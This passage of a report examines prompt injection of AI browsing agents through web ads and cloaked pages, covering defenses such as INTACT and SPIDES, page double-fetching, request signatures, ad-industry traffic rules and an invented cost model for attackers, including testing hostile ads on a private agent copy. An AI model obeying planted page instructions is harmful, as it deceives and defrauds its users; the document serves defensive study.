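Iqbal tested the design rather than the model by telling the model to obey planted instructions on copies of 1,091 real pages. A conventional agent, which read the whole page at once, followed 73.1% of the attacks. With INTACT, 12.8% got through, and each of those could at most trigger a request for the user's consent. Nearly all of these asked the agent to act on the attacker's own element, such as a "Continue" button. AdInject's ad made the same kind of request, so INTACT's protection against it would often depend on the user refusing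 consent.

INTACT took an average of 83 seconds to plan a task, while the conventional agent took 2.5 seconds. Iqbal expects that running more steps in parallel would reduce the delay. Because the model processes one element at a time, it also can't compare the prices of two products, a serious drawback for a shopping agent.

*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) relies on website operators to label their pages. A shop, for example, marks its product descriptions as trusted and its reviews and ads as untrusted. The agent's software then shows the main model placeholders instead of the untrusted text. A separate model that cannot take actions may read the hidden text and answer questions about it, but its answers are also hidden from the main model. If the main model requests the text itself, the software requires the user's approval before any later action that could have consequences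 on a site where the user may have an account.

Zverev and colleagues built 28 linked websites and 56 attacks, some of which came from ads and other third-party frames. They assumed that the attacker controlled the model's output whenever the model read untrusted text, so their results measure the barriers rather than the model's judgement. No attack succeeded against SPIDES, while 53.2% to 73.2% succeeded against SOPGuard. SPIDES completed 67.1% to 86.1% of ordinary tasks, depending on the model, and prompted the user for approval an average of 1.84 times per completed task. The tests assumed that the user never approved an unsafe request.

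SPIDES and INTACT would both have trouble with agent ads like Time's. INTACT trusts whatever the site's own server sends, and SPIDES trusts unlabelled text on any site the user has listed as trusted. An ad that the publisher inserts into its own page would therefore count as the publisher's text unless the publisher labelled it.

Time labels its ads, so an AI search system could store "sponsored by Ally" in a separate field with each piece of the ad. If the model used one of those pieces, ordinary software could add the disclosure to the answer, whether or not the model mentioned it. It is harder to decide how much of the answer to label. If one sentence in a long answer came from an ad, marking the whole answer as sponsored would be misleading, but a model that chooses which sentences to mark can make mistakes.

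### Fetching the page twice

Labels work only if the publisher is honest, but an AI company can find text shown only to agents without the publisher's help. Chen and colleagues recommend that answer engines also fetch each page as an ordinary browser and flag any text that appears only in the agent's copy. On Time's pages, this comparison would have isolated the whole ad, whether or not it carried markers.

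One browser copy isn't enough, because headlines and listings change between visits. When Chen and colleagues compared the agent's copy with only one browser copy, their method found 77% of the changes they had planted, down from 97% at the same false-alarm rate. An answer engine could save effort by taking a second browser copy only when the first differs from the agent's copy.

AI companies are better placed than outside researchers to compare the page their fetcher receives with the page a browser receives. If a site sends a hostile page only to Anthropic's published IP addresses, Anthropic still receives it whenever its fetcher visits. The company has to request the browser copy from an address that the site doesn't connect with it, or the site could send the hostile page both times.

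That creates a conflict with websites, since Cloudflare has accused Perplexity of posing as a browser to get into sites that had refused it. An AI company could reduce the conflict by making the second visit only to sites that have already admitted its declared agent, and by using the browser copy only for comparison, not to answer users' questions.

A difference between what a site sends to agents and to other visitors should prompt a closer look instead of automatic rejection. Two of the four sites where Chen and colleagues found text only for agents were offering help to programming agents. The comparison also misses instructions that a site sends to everyone and changes to images that leave the text unchanged.

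### What a signed request proves

Many sites refuse AI agents because anyone can copy an agent's name. Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard that lets an agent prove its identity with a digital signature. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, a draft dated 1 September, set out how it works:

1. The agent's operator creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and publishes the matching public key at a web address.
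2. The agent signs each request with the private key and includes the web address where the public key is.
3. The website fetches the public key, checks the signature and can then apply its own rules for that agent.

A valid signature proves that the request was signed with a key published at that address. The draft states that the signature does not prove who runs the agent, or that the agent is benign or has permission to make the request. Someone who intercepts a signed request may be able to reuse the signature on the same site until it expires. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours. *web-bot-auth*, a post on a personal blog, reports that OpenAI signs requests from its Operator agent and that Cloudflare, Amazon's cloud service and the hosting company Vercel already check such signatures.

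For agent ads, signatures would help most with billing. Oasy charges advertisers for each thousand views by bots, and a dishonest publisher could fake these views with a simple program that copies an agent's name. An advertiser that paid only for signed requests would be harder to cheat this way.

But the signature covers only the agent's request, not the page the site sends back. A dishonest site can use the signature to confirm that its visitor is an AI agent and then send a hostile page. Signatures could also make cloaking more precise. An ad reviewer without the AI company's key could no longer pass for its agent, so the reviewer would need the company's help to see what the agent sees.

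A website could also sign its pages. The signature would give an AI company strong evidence of what the site had sent, though the content could still be deceptive.

### Who could delist offenders

Search engines could punish cloaking because they controlled a site's place in the results. An AI company with its own search index has similar power, and Perplexity threatened to use it, warning that publishers with ads aimed at agents could lose standing. It is unclear whether other AI companies demote or remove sites for showing content only to agents.

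Other companies could act in narrower ways. A company whose agent fetches web pages can block known malicious addresses, even if it has no search index. Browser makers can use their existing blocklists, and Chrome already runs Google's Safe Browsing checks while its agent works. A company such as Cloudflare, which delivers pages for many sites, may be able to see both the version of a page sent to people and the version sent to agents, but those sites are its customers, so it may be reluctant to act against them.

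The penalty also has to fall on the party responsible. If an attacker posts a hostile review, removing the whole shop from an index would punish a victim of the attack. If an advertiser swaps an ad after it has been approved, the seller of the ad space should ban the advertiser and tell other sellers, which it can do only if it knows who the advertiser is. Delisting works better against a publisher that knowingly disguises ads as articles, because the publisher has an audience to lose, than against an attacker who can replace a week-old domain with a new one.

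An AI company that sells its own ads competes with the publishers it might remove. Outsiders could better judge whether a removal protected users or mainly weakened a competitor if the company published its rule, showed the evidence from both copies of the page and offered a way to appeal.

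## Controls that relied on a human viewer

Labels, complaint forms, warnings and clicks all depend on a person seeing something and reacting to it. An AI company can still fetch a page twice or demote a publisher even if no person looks at the ad.

### Disclosure labels

In the United States, an ad's format can make it deceptive even if every claim in it is true. The FTC (2015), the US consumer protection agency, explained that knowing something is an ad affects how much weight people give it and whether they open it. The test is whether the ad misleads "reasonable consumers" about its nature or source, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2015). The FTC has since revised its guides on paid endorsements and added a rule on customer reviews. Knowingly violating the reviews rule can bring civil penalties (Di Giacomo, *FTC Rules on Native Ads, Endorsements and Reviews for Sellers*).

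Article 26 of the European Union's Digital Services Act covers ads on online platforms such as social networks and marketplaces. According to the text in Prighter's *Advertising on online platforms*, each recipient of an ad must be able to tell, clearly and in real time, that it is an ad, on whose behalf it appears and who paid for it. Platforms often lack this information because automated auctions supply the ads, so EDAA's *I Might Be A Platform* recommends collecting it when the advertiser sets up the campaign and passing it along the chain.

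Both sets of rules assume that the person an ad is meant to influence is looking at it. When an assistant reads a page and writes an answer, it may see the ad's label but leave it out of the answer, as can happen with Time's agent ads.

US law might still apply to the answer. The FTC considers it deceptive to suggest that an ad comes from someone other than the advertiser, and an answer that repeats Ally's copy and cites Time does roughly that. But it is unclear who would be responsible, since Time disclosed the payment to the crawler and the AI company received no money. The EU rule fits less well because it applies to platforms that present ads on their own interfaces, and an answer that repeats an advertiser's claims is not obviously an ad.

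Ordinary disclosures already disappear in this way. Many product reviews contain affiliate links, which earn the site a fee when a reader buys something, and US sites have to disclose this. *Sponsored labels in AI answers miss the bigger trust problem* (Pachal, 2026) describes a study of the pages cited by ChatGPT, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity. About a quarter of the pages carried a commercial disclosure, and 86% of the answers cited at least one such page. Pachal says these disclosures almost never appear in the answer. Users could find them by following the citation, but when the Pew Research Center tracked Google use, people clicked a link inside an AI summary on only 1% of visits.

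Pachal nevertheless doubts that labels are the solution, because nearly every shopping answer would carry one and users might think the AI company had been paid. Pachal compares asking an AI for air fryer recommendations to hiring a researcher, whom the user trusts to take each source's commercial interests into account. That is a fair argument against labelling every answer, but an AI can account only for interests it has information about, and most of the paid items in Pouryousef and colleagues' study carried no explicit label.

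Labels never protected people well either. Native ads imitate the articles around them, and Pachal cites research in which fewer than 10% of consumers recognised such ads as advertising.

A publisher can at least make a label harder to lose. *Every Ad On My Network Was Invisible To Agents* (Lane, 2026) describes rules for any future ads in the machine-readable copies of Lane's sites. Advertising may make up at most 15% of a page. Software also cuts each finished page into 500-token pieces and rejects the ad if any piece containing advertising text doesn't name the brand. Naming a brand doesn't reveal that it paid, so a stricter check would also require the word "sponsored" in each of those pieces.

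### Complaints from people who saw the ad

Complaints have exposed bad ads since at least the attack on Falk in 2004. About 8% of the scam ads that Meta says it removed in a year had got past its own checks and came down only after somebody reported them.

An agent's user can usually complain only about the result, such as a strange charge, and may not know that an ad was involved, let alone which one. Many victims would not notice even the result, since the attacks in StakeBench often succeeded without disrupting the user's task.

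The closest substitute for a human viewer's complaint is one filed by the agent's software. That software already handles the text the model receives and the actions it takes, so it could save both, along with the page's address. It could then notify the seller of the ad space whenever the model detects a planted instruction or the browser blocks an action. Reports from agents that resist an attack could protect the users of weaker agents.

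As with repeated ad reviews, extra agents help most when they differ from one another. Several different models provide better coverage than the same number of copies of one model, because copies tend to react to the same text in the same way.

A model deceived by an ad won't report it. Automatic reports could reveal what users were reading, and a dishonest competitor could plant attack text beside a rival's ad to get the ad removed. A seller of ad space would therefore also need to run test agents on a random sample of pages and check what the agents clicked, bought or sent. This would uncover some attacks that neither the user nor the model had detected.

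### Warnings and confirmation prompts

Browser warnings are typically meant to alarm people, but they also offer a way to continue. The experiments with agents and ads did not test such warnings, but some agents readily accepted plain cookie dialogues or clicked pop-ups disguised as required checks. Such an agent might treat the button for ignoring a warning as one more step in its task.

The browser can instead block the page, remove the agent's option to continue and leave the decision to the user. This works regardless of how the model interprets the warning, but only if the page is on the blocklist.

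Confirmation prompts also return the decision to the user, who may notice an unfamiliar shop or a wrong price. The evidence is mixed on whether people consider such requests carefully. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, many visitors refused a request to send notifications, but nearly all completed the fake CAPTCHA, which looked like a routine step. When users have just assigned a task to their own agent, a request from it about that task probably feels more like the CAPTCHA.

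The tests of SPIDES assumed that users never approved an unsafe request, so they don't settle this. SPIDES averaged 1.84 prompts per completed task, so someone who gave it ten tasks a day would answer more than 6,700 prompts a year. If one in 1,000 were unsafe, the user would have to spot about seven unsafe requests among thousands of safe ones.

The user may also be away from the screen. DoubleVerify, which checks ad traffic for advertisers, had a researcher ask Perplexity's Comet browser to buy body lotion. Comet reported making dozens of clicks and searches (*Swat That Bot?*, 2025). Approving each one would take the user almost as long as shopping without the agent. Asking for approval once, before payment, is more practical, but by then an ad may already have determined which shop the agent chose.

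A useful prompt would therefore show how the agent reached the shop. Besides the shoes and the price, it could show that the agent followed an ad there and that the user has never bought anything from the shop. Ordinary software should take these facts from the browser's records, because a model misled by the ad might repeat its claims in the prompt.

### How an agent's click passes as a person's

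A browser treats a click as a sign of what the user wants, and an advertiser pays for it as a sign of interest. In a typical design, an agent's click passes for both:

1. The model chooses an element on the page, such as a button in an ad.
2. The agent's software sends the browser a mouse press and release at that position, often through an interface that programmers use to test websites.
3. The browser handles these as real mouse input, unlike a click that a page's own script tries to fake. The ad can then do things that require a click, such as opening a window or replacing the page.
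4. The browser follows the ad's link, which usually passes through the ad company's server. Google records a click when the request reaches that server, according to Google's *Industry standards for measuring clicks*.

None of these steps requires a person. Groups such as eGobbler had to find flaws in browsers to get around the click rule, but an ad that persuades an agent to click satisfies the rule without exploiting a browser flaw.

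Browsers could treat an agent's clicks differently from a person's, at least when the agent's software identifies them. For example, a browser could wait to open an ad's link until the user or a separate program approves the destination. Chrome plans a similar check on whether a new site is relevant to the agent's task.

### How the ad industry counts agents

Whether the advertiser pays for the click depends on whether the industry considers it invalid traffic, meaning ad views or clicks that advertisers should not pay for because no genuine potential customer made them. Google describes it as activity that doesn't come from "a real person with genuine interest" (Bjorke, 2025, *How we're using AI in new ways to fight invalid traffic*). Google's *Invalid clicks* classes clicks by bots and automated tools as invalid and says that advertisers don't pay for them. If Google finds such clicks only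 after billing, it may issue a credit, Search Engine Land reports.

The Media Rating Council (MRC), which accredits advertising measurement in the United States, sets the main standard for handling invalid traffic. Its *Invalid Traffic Detection and Filtration Standards Addendum* (2020) distinguishes two kinds. Routine checks can identify "general" invalid traffic, such as known crawlers. "Sophisticated" invalid traffic, which includes automated browsing and bots that pose as people, takes more analysis to detect. Accredited companies must remove known general invalid traffic from the figures used for billing. The MRC strongly encourages them to look for the sophisticated kind too, but does not require it.

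Many routine checks rely on the visitor's declared name. IAB (2016) describes a procedure in which a User-Agent string must match a list of accepted browsers and must not match a list of known bots, apart from specified exceptions. An agent that announces itself fails, but one that runs in the user's browser under an ordinary browser name can pass.

Some agents are easier to identify than others. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* says that ChatGPT's agent signs its requests. But Digiday's *When bots look like buyers* reports that the latest AI browsers are indistinguishable from people in websites' logs.

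The security company HUMAN classifies declared agents as general invalid traffic and undeclared or deceptive ones as sophisticated invalid traffic. *Seeing Beyond the Headlines* (Azad and Waters, 2026) adds that agents are not yet a main cause of abuse compared with established kinds of fraud.

Publishers can lose advertising because of these classifications. Digiday reports that a mid-sized advertiser stopped all its spending on the news site Salon after a measurement company, Integral Ad Science, flagged invalid traffic there. Salon's representative attributed this to a spike in agent visits and objected that many of the site's readers were people. An executive at Raptive, which manages advertising for publishers, had not found enough agent traffic to worry about.

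Others in the industry want to count traffic from some agents as valid, since an agent shopping for someone may lead to a sale. An AdExchanger article argues that the industry needs to separate wasteful or fraudulent traffic from agents that act for real people.

DoubleVerify has not drawn a clear line between valid and invalid agent traffic. MediaPost's *In Industry First, DoubleVerify Will Validate Non-Human Agent Traffic* (2025) reported that the company would let advertisers count ads served to validated agents, even if no human saw them. Yet DoubleVerify's own announcement (2025) listed sessions by agents in the Atlas and Comet browsers as a type of invalid traffic. A month later, the company said that clicks by AI browsers "may have business value".

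The industry's standards bodies have not resolved the question:

- The Media Rating Council's *MRC Guidance on Existing Standards for AI Use in Media Measurement* (2026) lists "human-involved" exposure of agents to ads among its grey areas. The MRC plans to publish draft AI standards for comment in early 2027, with a second phase by the middle of the year, as reported by Rijo (2026), in *Media Rating Council sets Q1 2027 draft for first AI measurement standards*.
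- IAB Tech Lab's draft guidance of May 2026 helps publishers decide which bots to admit. The options range from open access to strict limits, according to PPC Land (2026).
- The IAB planned to publish a framework on 12 November for crediting AI's role in sales. Asked what had been hardest for the working group to agree on, its head of AI said "everything", according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *IAB drafts AI advertising measurement framework as agents replace human clicks*.

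Rules on invalid traffic protect advertisers from paying for worthless views, but they don't necessarily protect agents from malicious ads. If an ad network recognises an agent before the auction and sends no ad, the agent is safe. But if the network serves the ad and later removes the view from the bill, the attacker has reached the agent for free.

HUMAN says it filters tens of millions of AI-associated bid requests a week, which should keep many ads from reaching agents. But filtering can fail even when a bot declares itself. The advertising research firm Adalytics found evidence that ad companies had billed advertisers for ads served to declared bots, including some on the industry's list of bots.

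### What $200 of advertising buys an attacker

In an invented example, an attacker pays $200 for 100,000 views of a hostile ad. People make up 95,000 of the views and click 0.1% of the time, for 95 clicks. Agents make up the other 5,000 and click 60% of the time, for 3,000 clicks.

The attacker can't choose who receives the ad, so the whole $200 counts as the cost of reaching either group. An attacker interested only in people pays about $2.11 per click, and one interested only in agents pays about 7 cents. The 60% is close to the rates ANGLER measured for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

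The cost per click rises quickly if fewer agents click or load the ad:

| Ad views by agents | Share that click | Agent clicks | Cost per agent click |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 60% | 3,000 | $0.07 |
| 5,000 | 10% | 500 | $0.40 |
| 5,000 | 1.9% | 95 | $2.11 |
| 5,000 | 0.1% | 5 | $40.00 |
| 500 | 60% | 300 | $0.67 |
| 0 | – | 0 | – |

If agents click at a rate of 1.9%, an agent's click costs the attacker the same as a person's. ANGLER measured a rate of 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, so in this example the attacker would get slightly more clicks for the same money from people than from agents using that model.

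In the last row, every agent fetches only the page's text and never loads the ad, so the $200 buys 100,000 views by people instead. Lane found this on the ad network Lane runs. All 220 of its ads load through a script, and a request under ClaudeBot's name received a page with an empty ad slot.

Agents probably account for less than 5% of ad views on most sites. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026) reports HUMAN's finding that agents produced 1.7% of AI-driven traffic in December 2025. But 77% of their activity was on product and search pages, where an attacker can choose to advertise. DoubleVerify found that AI bots made up to 15% of clicks in "unprotected media", but that figure includes scrapers as well as agents, and DoubleVerify sells the protection that such media lack.

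Clicks help an attacker only if they lead to victims. In ANGLER, 8.3% of ad attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended in harm. At that rate, $200 spent on 5,000 views would produce 415 harmful results, at about 48 cents each. If the viewers were human and 2% of those who clicked fell for the scam, the same $200 would produce about two victims, at $105 each.

ANGLER recorded no harm for GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Sonnet 5.5. If the true rate of harm were one in 1,000, the attacker would still get five victims at $40 each. A higher cost per victim doesn't necessarily make people less profitable targets, because a person drawn into an investment scam may lose far more than an agent can spend.

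The price also depends on how the attacker pays. At $1 per click, 3,000 agent clicks would cost $3,000, which would discourage attacks that earn little from each click. This deterrent would disappear if the ad platform classified those clicks as invalid and refunded them.

### What agents can do better than people

People were often bad at the checks that advertising left to them. For example, the fake advertising sites fooled victims with imitation login windows that showed Google's real address.

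An agent's software can read the actual address from the browser before it enters any password, and refuse if the password belongs to another site. It can run the same check at every login, whereas a person who is tired or in a hurry may skip it. This advantage depends on ordinary software making the comparison, because a model that judged the address from a screenshot could make the same mistake as the victims.

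An agent can also take the time to compare a suspicious page with the genuine site, which a person in a hurry might not look for. This comparison protected every model in Zscaler's DeBank test. But an attacker may also have planted the page an agent finds when it checks, so more research helps only if the sources are reliable.

AI agents can also be repaired faster. The 2006 MySpace banner succeeded because many people had not installed an existing patch. A company that runs a model on its own servers can update the model or its safeguards for every user at once.

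Some agents will miss such an update, including those people run on their own computers and those other companies built on older models. Retraining also tends only to make an attack less likely to work, whereas a patch can remove a software flaw completely.

Identical copies also share their weaknesses. If a hostile ad has a 1% chance of deceiving each of 1,000 people, independently of the others, about ten will fall for it. If 1,000 identical agents receive an ad with a 1% chance of working on their model, the average number of victims is also ten, but the ad usually deceives none of them and one time in 100 deceives all 1,000.

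The attacker can improve these odds by testing different ads on a private copy of the agent before buying any space. If each ad has an independent 1% chance of working, the attacker has a 95% chance of finding one that works within 300 attempts. Even that ad won't deceive every copy of the agent, because their tasks differ and their answers vary. The AI company may be able to protect every copy with one update, but it first has to learn about the attack, and perhaps no user has seen the ad.
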